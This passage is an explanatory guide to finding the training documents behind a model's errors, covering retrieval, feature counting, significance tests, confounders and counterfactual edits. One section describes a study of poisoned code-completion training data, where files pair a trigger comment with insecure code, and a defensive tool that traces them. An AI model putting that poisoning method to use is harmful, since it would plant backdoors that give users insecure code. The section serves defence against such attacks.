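The second part of the formula adjusts this weight. It equals 1 for a word that occurs once in a document of average length, 1.4 for two occurrences, and 2.0 for ten. It never exceeds 2.2, so a document cannot reach the top of the ranking just by repeating one word. In a document twice the average length, the value for a single occurrence is only 0.7.

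BM25 uses an inverted index, which stores a list of documents for each word, and scores only the documents listed under the query words. BM25 ignores word order, so "the critic hated the director" and "the director hated the critic" get the same score, and it misses synonyms. It is still competitive. In a test of recognising paraphrases, Yoneda and colleagues report scores of 82.8 for BM25, 84.3 for SoftMatcha 2 and 65.5 for infini-gram.

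### Embeddings

An embedding represents a whole text as a list of numbers. A separate model, called an encoder, produces embeddings and is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Developers run the encoder once on every document in the corpus and store the embeddings. They then run it on the flagged example and find the stored embeddings closest to its embedding.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings a and b and ignores their lengths:

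cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² × √Σ b_i²)

The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Comparing the query with every stored embedding is slow in a large corpus, so many indexes group the embeddings beforehand and check only the groups nearest to the query. This is much faster but can miss a close neighbour in another group.

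Embedding search can connect "Spielberg's dullest film in years" with "the director has never been so boring", although they share no important word. However, the developer can't easily see why two texts are close. Yoneda and colleagues describe the method as capturing only coarse similarity of topic. An encoder trained to recognise topics may not capture a text's tone, length or layout, any of which could be the feature that misled the model. The single embedding of a long document may also hardly reflect the one sentence that matters.

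### Neighbours inside the model

Similarity measured with the encoder may also differ from similarity in the model under investigation. Developers with access to the model can use its internal representations instead. Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers as the network processes a text. The developers record the list from one layer, often the last before the output, for the flagged example and every training example. They then compare each training example's list with the flagged example's by cosine similarity, as before.

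Comparing examples by their activations in one of the model's layers can find similarities that no reader would have noticed. In the pneumonia model, scans with a hospital's metal token might be close together in the last layer, even when the patients' lungs looked quite different. But the developers have to run the whole corpus through the model, and do so again whenever they retrain it. The choice of layer also matters, because the last layers largely reflect the answer the model is about to give.

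A training example's closeness to the flagged example in the model doesn't show that it caused the error. Wuhrmann and colleagues make this point about all methods based on similarity, which they contrast with more computationally demanding methods that estimate each example's influence, for instance from the gradients used in training. Similarity search gives developers a set of documents small enough to read and count.

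### CodeTracer: searching from a reported bad output

Few researchers have measured how well a search starting from a bad output finds the training examples that caused it, because those examples are normally unknown. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, avoided this problem by planting the examples themselves in training data for models that complete computer code. An attacker can publish files in which a certain comment is followed by insecure code, and a model trained on those files learns to write the insecure code whenever the comment appears.

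The researchers mixed 20 such files with 80,000 ordinary ones, or 140 files for one of the eight kinds of attack. They trained a model on the mixture and collected its insecure completions. Their system, CodeTracer, then had to find the planted files from these completions alone. It works in three stages:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the insecure completion and writes a structured summary of it. In one example, the summary describes a program that builds a web page from an unchecked file, lists other ways of writing the same code and quotes the relevant lines.
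2. An encoder designed for code turns those lines into an embedding. It also splits every training file into its functions and embeds each one separately. A file's score is the cosine similarity of its closest function, so harmless code elsewhere in the file can't hide the insecure part. The system keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.
3. GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 files with the summary and answers whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

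CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files on average, for all eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code. Ten other methods missed between 17% and 100%. One search took 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. Removing the files that CodeTracer identified reduced the attacks' success rate from between 17% and 89% to at most 3%, which is good evidence that the search had found the cause.

CodeTracer wrongly identified between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 ordinary files, a false alarm rate below 0.1%. The rate is low partly because CodeTracer examined only 500 files in the third stage, which capped the rate at about 0.6%. It wrongly identified between 5% and 15% of the roughly 480 ordinary files among those 500. For the seven attacks with 20 planted files, most of the files it identified were therefore ordinary. Some of these may contain the same insecure code through an honest mistake, and a developer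 might want to remove them too.

Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* notes that all three kinds of insecure code are common in ordinary software. A low rate of false alarms therefore means little unless the ordinary files include enough code that resembles the planted kind. The article also notes that GPT-4.1 both writes the summary and judges the files. This concern seems less serious, because Gao and colleagues tried five other models, including one from a different company, and none missed more than 4% in the case they tested.

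When the researchers replaced the code search with one based on text similarity, the system missed 40% to 95% of the planted files. It missed 31% to 51% when they removed the summary, and 40% to 85% when they replaced the final verdict with a clustering method.

CodeTracer solves an easier problem than a corpus scan in one respect, because each planted file contains the fault and a language model can recognise it by reading that file alone. Gao and colleagues exclude errors that come from imbalances in the data. In the invented film corpus, the 64 positive reviews that mention Spielberg may all be sound and correctly labelled. The model goes wrong because they outnumber the 16 negative ones four to one, which a reader couldn't tell from any single review.

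### Why similar documents share the suspected feature

A feature can be over-represented among the retrieved documents only because the search selected for it. Suppose a search for reviews similar to "Spielberg's dullest film in years" returns 100 of the 10,000 reviews, including all 80 that mention Spielberg. The name occurs in 80% of the retrieved reviews but in only 0.8% of the corpus. This hundredfold difference is not evidence that the model learned the name wrongly, because a search from a sentence about Spielberg that the model had classified correctly could give the same figure.

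The developers should instead compare the share of positive reviews among the retrieved documents with the name, among those without it, and in a random sample of the corpus. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| Group | Reviews | Positive in the first outcome | Positive in the second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, with the name | 80 | 64 (80%) | 64 (80%) |
| Retrieved, without the name | 20 | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) |
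| Random sample of the corpus | 500 | 250 (50%) | 250 (50%) |

If similar reviews without the name are no more positive than reviews in general, the name is a good candidate. If they are just as positive as those with the name, the association probably comes from something that all the retrieved reviews share, such as being short. A comparison with the random sample alone would make the name look responsible in both cases. The sample is quick to draw. Khan and colleagues drew 100 random sequences from a corpus of a million documents in less than a tenth of a second.

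The comparison within the retrieved documents has a less obvious flaw. A review without the name is retrieved only if it resembles the query in some other way. If ten reviews contain "dullest", BM25 gives that word a weight of 6.9, more than the 4.8 for "Spielberg". Many of the retrieved reviews without the name may be there because they contain "dullest", and those are likely to be negative. The name would then look more positive than it is by comparison.

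Developers can avoid this by removing the suspected feature from the query. A search for "dullest film in years" selects reviews whether or not they mention Spielberg. Only 80 reviews in the corpus mention him, so the results may include few of them. It can be better to find all 80 by exact search, remove his name from each, and search for the most similar reviews that never mention him. The two groups are then similar in everything the search can measure except the name.

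Neighbours found using the model's own representations are the hardest to use for this comparison. If the model has wrongly classified the flagged sentence as positive, its last layer will tend to place the sentence near other texts it classifies as positive, most of which will also have positive labels. A high share of positive neighbours then partly results from the error being investigated. Using an earlier layer or a separate encoder reduces this effect.

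### How many documents to keep

The number of retrieved documents also changes the result. In the example, the name occurs in 80% of the 100 closest reviews. If the developers keep 1,000, the same 80 reviews make up 8%, and if they keep all 10,000, 0.8%. If the list is very short, every document may contain the name, leaving none without it for comparison. Most documents in a very long list have little to do with the flagged example, so the developers are in effect comparing it with the whole corpus.

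Results can also become less accurate as the list grows. Gottesman and colleagues found that as they kept more chunks, the share that were correct fell to 27% for text search with aliases but stayed at or above 97% for their labelled index. Counting features in the longer text-search list would mostly count irrelevant text.

A short list can leave out documents that matter. Gao and colleagues varied the number of files that CodeTracer kept for one kind of insecure code. With 250 files, it missed 5% to 9% of the planted files, depending on the attack. With 500 it missed at most 3%, and with 1,000 at most 2%. With 5,000 it missed 1% to 4%. The slight rise at 5,000 probably comes from variation in the language model's verdicts, because the longer list contains every file from the shorter ones.

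CodeTracer's developers could choose a good list length because they knew which files they had planted. Investigators usually don't know this, so it is safest to repeat the comparison with lists of several lengths. A gap between the classes that appears with 100 documents and disappears with 200 may only reflect where the list ended.

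## Counting features by class and testing the difference

Once developers have retrieved documents like the flagged example, or decided to use the whole corpus, they count how often each candidate feature occurs in each class. Ranking the features is harder than counting them. Ranking by the size of the gap between classes tends to put very rare features first, and many of those gaps are due to chance. Ranking by statistical significance can put very common features first even when their frequency hardly differs between classes.

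### What to count

A program can count how often each word appears in a corpus, so nobody needs to suspect a particular word beforehand. Length and formatting are also easy to count, but someone has to choose the cut-offs, such as whether a "short" email has fewer than 50 words or fewer than 100. Developers who try several cut-offs and report only the one with the largest gap between classes are more likely to report a coincidence.

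Some researchers delete very common words such as "the" and "her" before counting. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008), which compares the vocabulary of Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate, argues against this because "her" is a political word in a debate about abortion. The same advice applies to corpus scans, since the deleted words often include "no" and "not", which can be strong signs of contradiction in corpora like MNLI.

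A program can't count a property such as an apologetic tone until something has judged whether each text has it. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), GPT-3 reads small samples from two groups of texts and proposes differences between them, and a second language model checks each proposal on a larger sample. A later version of the method, described in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), collects 60 proposals and discards any for which chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one in more than 1 in 1,000 tests.

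The judging model makes mistakes, which can hide a real difference between the classes but can create a false one only if they are more common in one class. Suppose that 30% of the texts in one class and 10% in the other have an apologetic tone. If the judge misses a fifth of the apologetic texts and wrongly marks a tenth of the others in each class, it will report 31% and 17%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14.

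Judging every text for every property is expensive. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper way to check thousands of properties at once. A sparse autoencoder is a network that turns a language model's internal activations into a long list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given word. Each number tends to correspond to one recognisable concept, such as dogs. The method runs documents through a language model, records which concepts appear in each, and compares their frequencies between datasets. Finding differences this way cost between an eighth and a half as much as asking a language model to find them.

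They also hid 10 unusual texts, some of them in Croatian and full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder's counts revealed the planted combinations, while a language model that read the same texts found them only when the texts were in certain orders. But a language model names the autoencoder's concepts, and the names can be wrong, so Jiang and colleagues had another model check their main findings against the texts.

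A feature's frequency alone is weak evidence that it is worth investigating. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ranked autoencoder features by how often they were active, which selected features that were active almost everywhere. All the supposedly most interpretable features had "the" as their top word.

### The table of counts

Suppose a corpus holds 20,000 emails and 2,000 of them are spam, a base rate of 10%. The word "invoice" occurs in 400 emails, and 120 of those are spam.

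| | Spam | Not spam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "invoice" | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Does not contain it | 1,880 | 17,720 | 19,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |

The lift for "invoice" is:

lift = P(spam | "invoice") / P(spam) = 0.30 / 0.10 = 3

Many papers use pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead:

PMI(word, class) = log [P(word, class) / (P(word) × P(class))]

PMI is the logarithm of the lift, because P(word, class) / P(word) equals P(class | word). For "invoice", the PMI is 1.10 using natural logarithms. Both measures rank the words for a given class in the same order.

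Both measures are also unreliable for rare words. Suppose "escrow" occurs in only four emails, three of them spam. Its spam share is 75% and its lift is 7.5, so it ranks well above "invoice". But if one of the three spam emails had used another word instead, its lift would have been 6.7, and if two had, it would have been 5.

Jiang and colleagues use normalised PMI, which is PMI divided by −log P(word, class). This reduces the advantage of rare words but doesn't always remove it. For example, the rare word "escrow" still ranks above "invoice", with a score of 0.23 compared with 0.21.

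### Could chance explain the gap?

A significance test takes the number of occurrences into account. It starts by assuming that the word has nothing to do with the class, so each email containing it is spam with probability p0, the base rate. If n emails contain the word and a share p̂ of them is spam, the test statistic is:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0 × (1 − p0) / n)

The denominator is the standard deviation of the share, which is the typical amount it would vary by chance. For "invoice" it is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015. The observed share is 0.20 above the base rate, so z is about 13. An unrelated word would practically never produce a gap this large.

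The same formula gives a z of 4.3 for "escrow", which would correspond to a probability of less than 1 in 100,000. That is misleading, because the formula relies on an approximation that works poorly for four emails. The exact binomial probability of at least three spam emails out of four is:

4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037

This is about 1 in 270. Developers should use the exact calculation whenever the counts are this small.

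The test also assumes that the emails are independent, but in many corpora they are not. If 100 of the 120 spam emails with "invoice" were copies of a single message, removing the duplicates would leave 21 spam emails out of 301, a spam share of 7%. The original z of 13 would have been mostly due to that one repeated message.

### Testing thousands of words

A result that would occur by chance once in 270 tests is fairly strong evidence if the developers tested only "escrow", but weak evidence if they tested every word in the corpus and then noticed "escrow" at the top of the list. With 28,000 words and a significance level of 0.01, they should expect up to about 280 unrelated words to pass the test.

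The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each word must then have a probability below 0.01 / 28,000, or about 1 in 2.8 million, which corresponds to a z of about 5. "Invoice" passes easily, but "escrow" would have to occur in about 12 emails, at the same 75% spam share, to pass.

The correction is so strict that a word that occurs in six or fewer emails in this corpus can't pass, even if all of those emails are spam. Failing the test therefore shows only that the corpus holds too little evidence, not that the word is harmless.

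A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies it to autoencoder features in a sentiment task. For each feature, the method creates an artificial copy with no connection to the label, and it keeps only the features that clearly outperform their copies. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, it kept 129 of 512 candidates, so about 13 of those 129 may be false. Some of the remaining 75% may be real features that the test was too weak to confirm, so the paper's conclusion that they represent noise or spurious correlations is too strong.

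For a corpus scan, the choice of correction depends on how much work it takes to check each candidate. If testing the trained model on a candidate takes a few minutes, 13 false leads among 129 are acceptable. If each candidate requires new data and another training run, the stricter correction is better.

Developers can also split the documents at random, look for candidate features in one part and test them in the other. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* does this with its autoencoder features. The correction is then much smaller, because it covers only the candidates chosen in the first part. Splitting the documents is especially useful when a language model proposes the features, because the model may describe a coincidence in the texts it has read. That coincidence is unlikely to recur in the other part.

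Many studies use a fixed cut-off instead of a statistical test. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) searched 238,766 pairs of Chinese questions, each labelled by whether the two questions had the same meaning. They called a word biased if it occurred in at least three pairs and at least 80% of those pairs had the same label. By this rule, 27% of all words were biased. One was the word for "handy", which occurred in 35 pairs, 33 of them matches, and this is unlikely to be a coincidence. But a word that occurs in only three pairs qualifies if all three have the same label, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time if the two labels were equally common. The list therefore probably includes many coincidences.

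Raising the minimum number of occurrences does not solve the problem, because it removes the rarest features and the next rarest take their place. Monroe and colleagues cite a published list of the baby names that best indicate educated parents, which included only names that occurred at least 10 times. They suspect that the names at the top occurred barely more than 10 times.

### Significant but trivial

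In a very large corpus, the test has the opposite weakness, because even a very small difference can pass it. Suppose the base rate is still 10%, but 400,000 emails contain "regards" and 10.5% of them are spam. The standard deviation of the share is then 0.0005, so z is 10.5 and the word passes even the corrected threshold. But the lift is just 1.05. In a word-counting classifier like the one for film reviews, a weight that matched this difference would raise a probability of 50% to about 51.4%.

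It is therefore best to report the lift with a range of plausible values. The last column of the table gives 95% intervals, which show how precisely the counts determine the lift.

| Word | Emails with the word | Spam share | Lift | z | 95% interval for the lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| escrow | 4 | 75% | 7.5 | 4.3 (unreliable) | 1.9 to 9.9 |
| invoice | 400 | 30% | 3.0 | 13.3 | 2.6 to 3.4 |
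| regards | 400,000 | 10.5% | 1.05 | 10.5 | 1.04 to 1.06 |

The interval for "escrow" ranges from a moderate association to a near-certain sign of spam. The interval for "regards" is very narrow, but every value in it is too small to explain a serious error. Sorting words by the lower end of the interval puts "invoice" first, which is the right order for an investigation. These intervals don't correct for the number of words tested, so they should supplement the test, not replace it.

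### The log-odds ratio with a prior

Monroe and colleagues developed another way to handle rare and common words together. They compare the odds of a word in two classes, after adding some imaginary occurrences to both:

d = log [(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − log [(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

variance of d ≈ 1 / (y₁ + a) + 1 / (y₂ + a)

z = d / √variance

The symbols are:

- y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two classes.
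- n₁ and n₂ are the total counts for each class.
- A is the total number of imaginary observations added to each class.
- a is the part of A that goes to this word, in proportion to its overall frequency.

The imaginary observations are a prior, a starting assumption that the word is equally common in both classes. Real data has to outweigh it. The prior also prevents an infinite result when a word never occurs in one class.

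Monroe and colleagues count words, but the formula also works for counts of emails that contain a word. In this example, we add 500 imaginary emails to each class, of which 10 contain "invoice" and 0.1 contain "escrow". The log-odds ratio d is then 1.24 for "invoice" and 3.04 for "escrow", so the rare word still looks more extreme. Dividing d by its standard deviation reverses the order, giving a z of 11.7 for "invoice" and 2.7 for "escrow".

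Their comparison of Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000 shows the same effects in real text. Subtracting one party's word shares from the other's gave lists dominated by "to" for the Democrats and "the" for the Republicans. The plain log-odds ratio favoured obscure words such as "bankruptcy" and "Chinese". The odds of a Republican saying "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for "baby". Dividing by the standard deviation gave lists that reflected the actual dispute, with "women" and "right" on one side and "baby" and "procedure" on the other.

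Some very common words remained. Basing the prior on Senate speeches about all topics replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the top 20 Republican words with words such as "infant" and "brutal".

Researchers still use this method for small collections or classes of very different sizes. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), for example, used it to find words that were more common in language models' explanations of psychiatric diagnoses than in those of human professionals. When each class has many examples, the z-test gives similar results and is easier to explain.

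### How annotators left clues in SNLI

Two well-known analyses of SNLI, an earlier corpus of the same kind as MNLI, used different measures. To build SNLI, crowd workers read photo captions. For each caption, they had to write one sentence that was definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that was possibly true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). The correct label should therefore depend on how the new sentence relates to the caption.

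In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It labeled 67% of the test examples correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it labeled 52% to 54% correctly, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

The researchers then used PMI to find the words responsible. To prevent rare words from dominating, they added 100 to each word's count in each class. If the three classes are equally common and a word occurs four times, three of them under contradiction, this lowers its contradiction share from 75% to 34%, almost the base rate. For a word with 3,000 of its 4,000 occurrences under contradiction, the share falls only to 72%.

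The over-represented words suggested how the workers had saved time. For true sentences, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". For neutral sentences, they added details like "tall" or "sad", or invented a purpose. For contradictions, they used "nobody", "no" and "never", or wrote that someone was "sleeping", which contradicts nearly any activity. "Cat" was common in contradictions too, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

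Gururangan and colleagues traced some of these habits to the instructions. Workers saw an example with a caption about two dogs running through a field. The true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and the neutral sentence described puppies running "to catch a stick".

Sentence length also differed by class. Half of the sentences with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Workers seem to have written many true sentences by deleting words from the caption. In 8.8% of entailments, every word came from the caption, compared with 0.2% of the other sentences. Counting single words could not have revealed this pattern, because finding it requires comparing each sentence with its caption.

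### Gardner and colleagues' theory of biased collection

Gardner and colleagues argue that no single word should carry information about the label. If so, the natural value for p0 in the z-test is 1/2 for two balanced labels or 1/3 for SNLI's three. Their model of biased collection explains why the proportions in real corpora differ from these values.

That model is the source of the share 1/(2 − r) given earlier, where r is the probability that the collector discards a negative example with the word. After each discard, the collector draws again. Let f be the share of examples with the word before any discards, half of them positive. A positive example with the word can enter the corpus in the first draw, with probability f/2, or after a discarded draw, which has probability f × r/2. Its overall probability is therefore:

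P(positive, word) = f/2 + (f × r/2) × P(positive, word)

P(positive, word) = f / (2 − f × r)

The same reasoning for all examples with the word gives:

P(word) = (2f − f × r) / (2 − f × r)

Dividing the first probability by the second gives the share of positives among examples with the word:

P(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

The frequency f cancels out. The share is one half when r is 0, and every example with the word is positive when r is 1. "Nobody" in SNLI is close to the second case, because nearly all its occurrences are in examples labeled contradiction.

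The share in an actual corpus varies around this value. With n examples containing the word, its variance is the usual binomial one:

variance = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² × n)

A larger n reduces this variance, which makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't remove it. If r is 0.1, the expected share is 52.6%. With 100 examples, the expected z is about 0.5, too small to notice. With 10,000 examples, it is about 5.3, enough to pass the corrected threshold from the email example.

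A larger corpus will have more significant words than a smaller one, even if its collectors were no more biased. When Gardner and colleagues tested a random sample of about a quarter of SNLI, far fewer words were significant than in the full corpus. The number of significant words is therefore a poor way to judge which of two corpora is more biased, unless they are about the same size.

Adding annotators can help even when adding examples doesn't. If one person tends to use a word in positive examples and another tends to use it in negative ones, their habits partly cancel out. This fails when all the annotators have the same habit. SNLI's workers, for instance, may have picked up a shared habit from the same example about animals and sticks.

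### What the z-test found in SNLI

Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI at a significance level of 0.01 with the Bonferroni correction. A word that occurs 100 times is significant if at least about 57% of its occurrences are under one label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, the threshold is only about 36%, slightly more than the 33% expected by chance.

The z-test found many more associated words than a PMI analysis would find. Because SNLI's labels are equally common, PMI ranks words by the share of their occurrences that fall under a label, regardless of how often they occur. The z-test also picks out frequent words with moderate shares. The words "to" and "for" had the highest z-statistics for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment. These words fit the habits that Gururangan and colleagues described. For example, the neutral sentence "A woman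 is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", from the corpus, uses both "to" and "for" to state an invented purpose.

The difference between the two methods is partly about what counts as important. PMI is better for finding words that almost determine the label, such as "nobody". Gardner and colleagues argue that weaker associations also matter, and they found that trained models responded to words with high z values. When a model makes a single confident error, a word with a large lift is still the more likely cause. A slight excess of "to" is more likely to matter in combination with other small clues.

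The same test on another task produced an exception to their general claim. The task was to decide whether a phrase belongs to the verb, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". After "have", a phrase beginning with "of" almost always belongs to the noun. The researchers accept that this association comes from English grammar and isn't an artifact. Even under their strict definition, someone has to look at the significant features before calling them faults.

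### Length, topic and source as confounders

A significant gap can also arise because the feature tends to occur with something else that is associated with the class, which statisticians call a confounder. Suppose the 20,000 emails came from a shop's public address and from its staff's private addresses.

| Source | All emails | Spam share | Emails with "invoice" | Spam among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
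| Public address | 2,500 | 38% | 300 | 114 (38%) |
| Staff addresses | 17,500 | 6% | 100 | 6 (6%) |
| Total | 20,000 | 10% | 400 | 120 (30%) |

These are the same 120 spam emails out of 400 that gave a lift of 3. But within each source, emails with "invoice" are no more likely to be spam than emails without it. The word looked suspicious only because it is common in emails to the public address, which also has the highest proportion of spam.

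Counting within groups like these is called stratification. To combine the groups into one test, developers compare the observed number of spam emails O with the number expected from each group's own base rate:

z = (O − Σ n_s × p_s) / √(Σ n_s × p_s × (1 − p_s))

Here n_s is the number of emails with the word in group s, and p_s is that group's base rate. The expected number of spam emails is 300 × 0.38 + 100 × 0.06 = 120, which equals the observed number, so z falls from 13 to 0. If 150 of the emails had been spam, with the same base rates, z would have been 3.4.

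This result explains where the association came from, but the classifier may still learn to rely on the word. If it is given only the text of an email and not the address, "invoice" still predicts spam in training. If the confounder is visible in the text, as length is, the classifier could learn that instead, and the word would add little. Developers should keep both the word and the confounder as candidates until they have tested the model.

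Real text has many confounders of this kind. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) cites a study in which mentions of national parks predicted a US politician's party. Parks are not a partisan subject, but some states have more public land than others. Monroe and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing speeches on a single topic. When they compared male and female senators, they looked only at Democrats, because most of the women were Democrats and party also affects language.

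Length may have influenced the SNLI results too. Neutral sentences are longer, and Gardner and colleagues counted each appearance of a word separately, so even a word spread evenly through the text would appear more often in neutral sentences. If neutral sentences averaged 9 words and the others 7.5, such a word would have 37.5% of its appearances in neutral sentences, and with 10,000 appearances it would pass the test. Counting words in the captions as well would weaken this effect, because each caption appears with all three labels. Still, some of the excess of "to" and "for" may be due to length alone. Comparing sentences of equal length would help separate the two explanations.

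Du and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they examined how biased words affected trained models. On one test set, words associated with "no match" did not seem to push the models towards that answer. They suspected that the models' answers also depended on how many words the two questions shared, so they looked only at pairs that differed by a few edits. The expected effect then appeared, and it was largest for pairs that differed by at most one edit.

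### When there are too many groups

Stratification becomes difficult with several confounders. Five ranges of length, ten topics and four sources make 200 groups, and the 400 emails with "invoice" would average two per group. Regression handles this by estimating all the associations together:

log [P(spam) / P(not spam)] = b₀ + b₁ × invoice + b₂ × public address + b₃ × length

The variables "invoice" and "public address" are 1 if they apply to an email and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b₁ measures the association between the word "invoice" and spam among emails with the same source and length. If length makes no further difference in the example above, b₁ is 0. The same approach is useful for preference data, where a longer response also has more room for headings and lists.

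A single coefficient can still mislead if the association changes direction between groups. A word might indicate spam at the public address and genuine business at the staff addresses, and the two effects could cancel out. Adding a product term, b₄ × invoice × public address, lets the coefficient differ between the sources. In an extreme form of this problem, known as Simpson's paradox, an association can have one direction in every group and the opposite direction in the combined data.

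Xu and colleagues tested remedies for both problems on summaries of US Congress bills, in which they had planted known differences between two sets of texts. When the relevant topics were rare in one set, the best method subtracted each topic's average from its data and gave the rare topics more weight. With the strongest imbalance, it scored 0.53 out of 1 for recovering the planted differences, compared with 0.23 for a regression that ignored topics. Product terms didn't help, scoring 0.21, because there were too few examples to estimate so many coefficients.

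When the researchers made the differences reverse direction between bills from before and after 2011, only the method with product terms recovered them. The subtraction method assumes that a difference has the same direction in every group. Developers usually don't know beforehand whether this holds, so they should look at the larger groups separately before relying on any combined figure.

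## Confirming that the model uses the feature, and correcting the data

A feature can pass every test for chance and confounding and still have nothing to do with the error. To find out whether the model relies on the feature, developers have to change the input or the training corpus and see how the model's answers change. Editing the input takes seconds. Changing the corpus and retraining is much slower, but it shows whether the data caused the fault.

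### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit changes one feature of an input and leaves the rest alone. Suppose the word-counting classifier scores "Spielberg's dullest film in years" by adding weights of 1.2 for "spielberg", −0.9 for "dullest" and a total of 0.1 for the other words. The sum is 0.4, so the classifier gives the sentence a 60% probability of being positive. If the developers replace the name with that of a director whose weight is 0, the sum falls to −0.8 and the probability to 31%. The classification changes from positive to negative, although both sentences are equally negative about the film.

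A single edit can mislead, because the new name may have a weight of its own. "Seagal" would lower the probability further and exaggerate the effect of "Spielberg". Developers therefore use several replacements in many sentences and average the change:

effect = (1/n) × Σ [p(original sentence i) − p(edited sentence i)]

They should also edit some words they don't suspect. If swapping "film" for "picture" changes the probability as much as changing the name does, the model is sensitive to wording in general rather than to the name in particular.

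Deleting the word is simpler than replacing it, but may leave an ungrammatical sentence that the model handles oddly. Length is even harder to change on its own, because cutting an email from 200 words to 50 also changes what it says. The best option is to change the length in several different ways and see whether the effect persists.

Dixon and colleagues made counterfactual edits on a large scale by filling template sentences with identity terms. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don’t Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, ran this test on BERT after training it on the same Wikipedia comments. BERT wrongly flagged 7.3% of the harmless sentences on average across about 50 identity terms, but it flagged practically all of those with "gay" or "homosexual".

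If an edit has no effect, it is less certain whether the model uses the feature. For example, a classifier may have learned to associate praise with both Spielberg's name and the titles of his films, so it could still label a sentence that mentions both as positive when only the name changes. Developers can check this by editing the related features together.

### Single-word inputs

Swapping words works badly for suspected words such as "to" and "there", because most replacements turn the sentence into nonsense. Gardner and colleagues therefore gave their models each word on its own. SNLI's examples are pairs of sentences, so they made two inputs for each word, one with the word as the first sentence and the second left empty, and one the other way round. They then averaged the two probabilities that the model gave to the label in question.

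For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics with the 50 words with the lowest, leaving out words that occurred fewer than 20 times in the corpus. A model that ignored single words would give both groups about the same average probability. The actual differences were:

| Corpus | Label | Extra probability for strongly associated words |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | 14.7 points |
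| SNLI | Neutral | 7.9 points |
| SNLI | Contradiction | 12.5 points |
| RTE | Entailment | 2.2 points |

RTE, a corpus for a similar task, has about a hundredth of SNLI's data, and Gardner and colleagues think this is why the effect is smaller there. That fits their theory, but they tested RTE with RoBERTa and SNLI with ALBERT, so the choice of model may also have contributed.

They warn that single words are very unnatural inputs and may not show how a model treats the same words in context. As a rough illustration, suppose a word raises the probability of a label from 33% to 48% when the model has no other evidence. If it added the same amount to the label's score in a full sentence, it would raise a probability of 50% to about 65%, but a probability of 95% only to about 97%. The word could therefore change the predicted label when the rest of the sentence leaves the model unsure, but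 would rarely do so otherwise.

The figures are also averages over 50 words, so they don't show that the model uses any particular word. They are good evidence that weak associations affect models in general, but a developer who suspects one word still needs to test it by editing real sentences.

### Associations that the model ignores

Some researchers prefer to start with the model instead of the corpus. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) give two reasons in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*: corpus statistics don't show what matters to the model, and, citing Eisenstein, a model doesn't pick up every correlation in its data. For example, neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on the MNLI pattern of "always" followed by "never".

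Their alternative uses salience maps, which give every word in an input a number for its importance to the model's answer. The version they chose measures how strongly the answer would respond to a tiny change in the list of numbers representing the word:

salience(word) = length of the gradient of the model's score with respect to the word's embedding

They kept the five most salient words of each review and grouped reviews whose salient words were similar. Among 2,500 film reviews that BERT had classified as negative, one group's most salient words were almost all digits. These reviews contained ratings such as "3 out of 10", which reveal the sentiment without the rest of the text. At least 12% of all reviews in the collection contained such a rating.

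The researchers repeated the grouping with words weighted by PMI. Ratings appeared in 245 of the 2,500 reviews (9.8%). They appeared in 98% of the reviews in the best group from the salience maps, but in 12% of those in the best group from PMI, hardly more than in a random selection. The digit "3" has a low PMI on its own because it also occurs in positive reviews, and only the whole phrase reveals the rating.

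This result is a good argument against counting only single words, but a weaker one against counting in general, because a program that counted the phrase "3 out of 10" would have found the association easily. Even the best group from the salience maps contained only half of the reviews with ratings, mostly because the maps gave the digits little weight in the others. Another popular way of calculating salience did poorly on the same task.

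Developers who have scanned a corpus should therefore test the model before they spend money on correcting the data. They can also start with the model, using salience maps to see which words influence its output in the flagged example, and then count those words in the corpus. This leaves fewer features to count, so the correction for multiple tests is less severe.

### Retraining without the suspect documents

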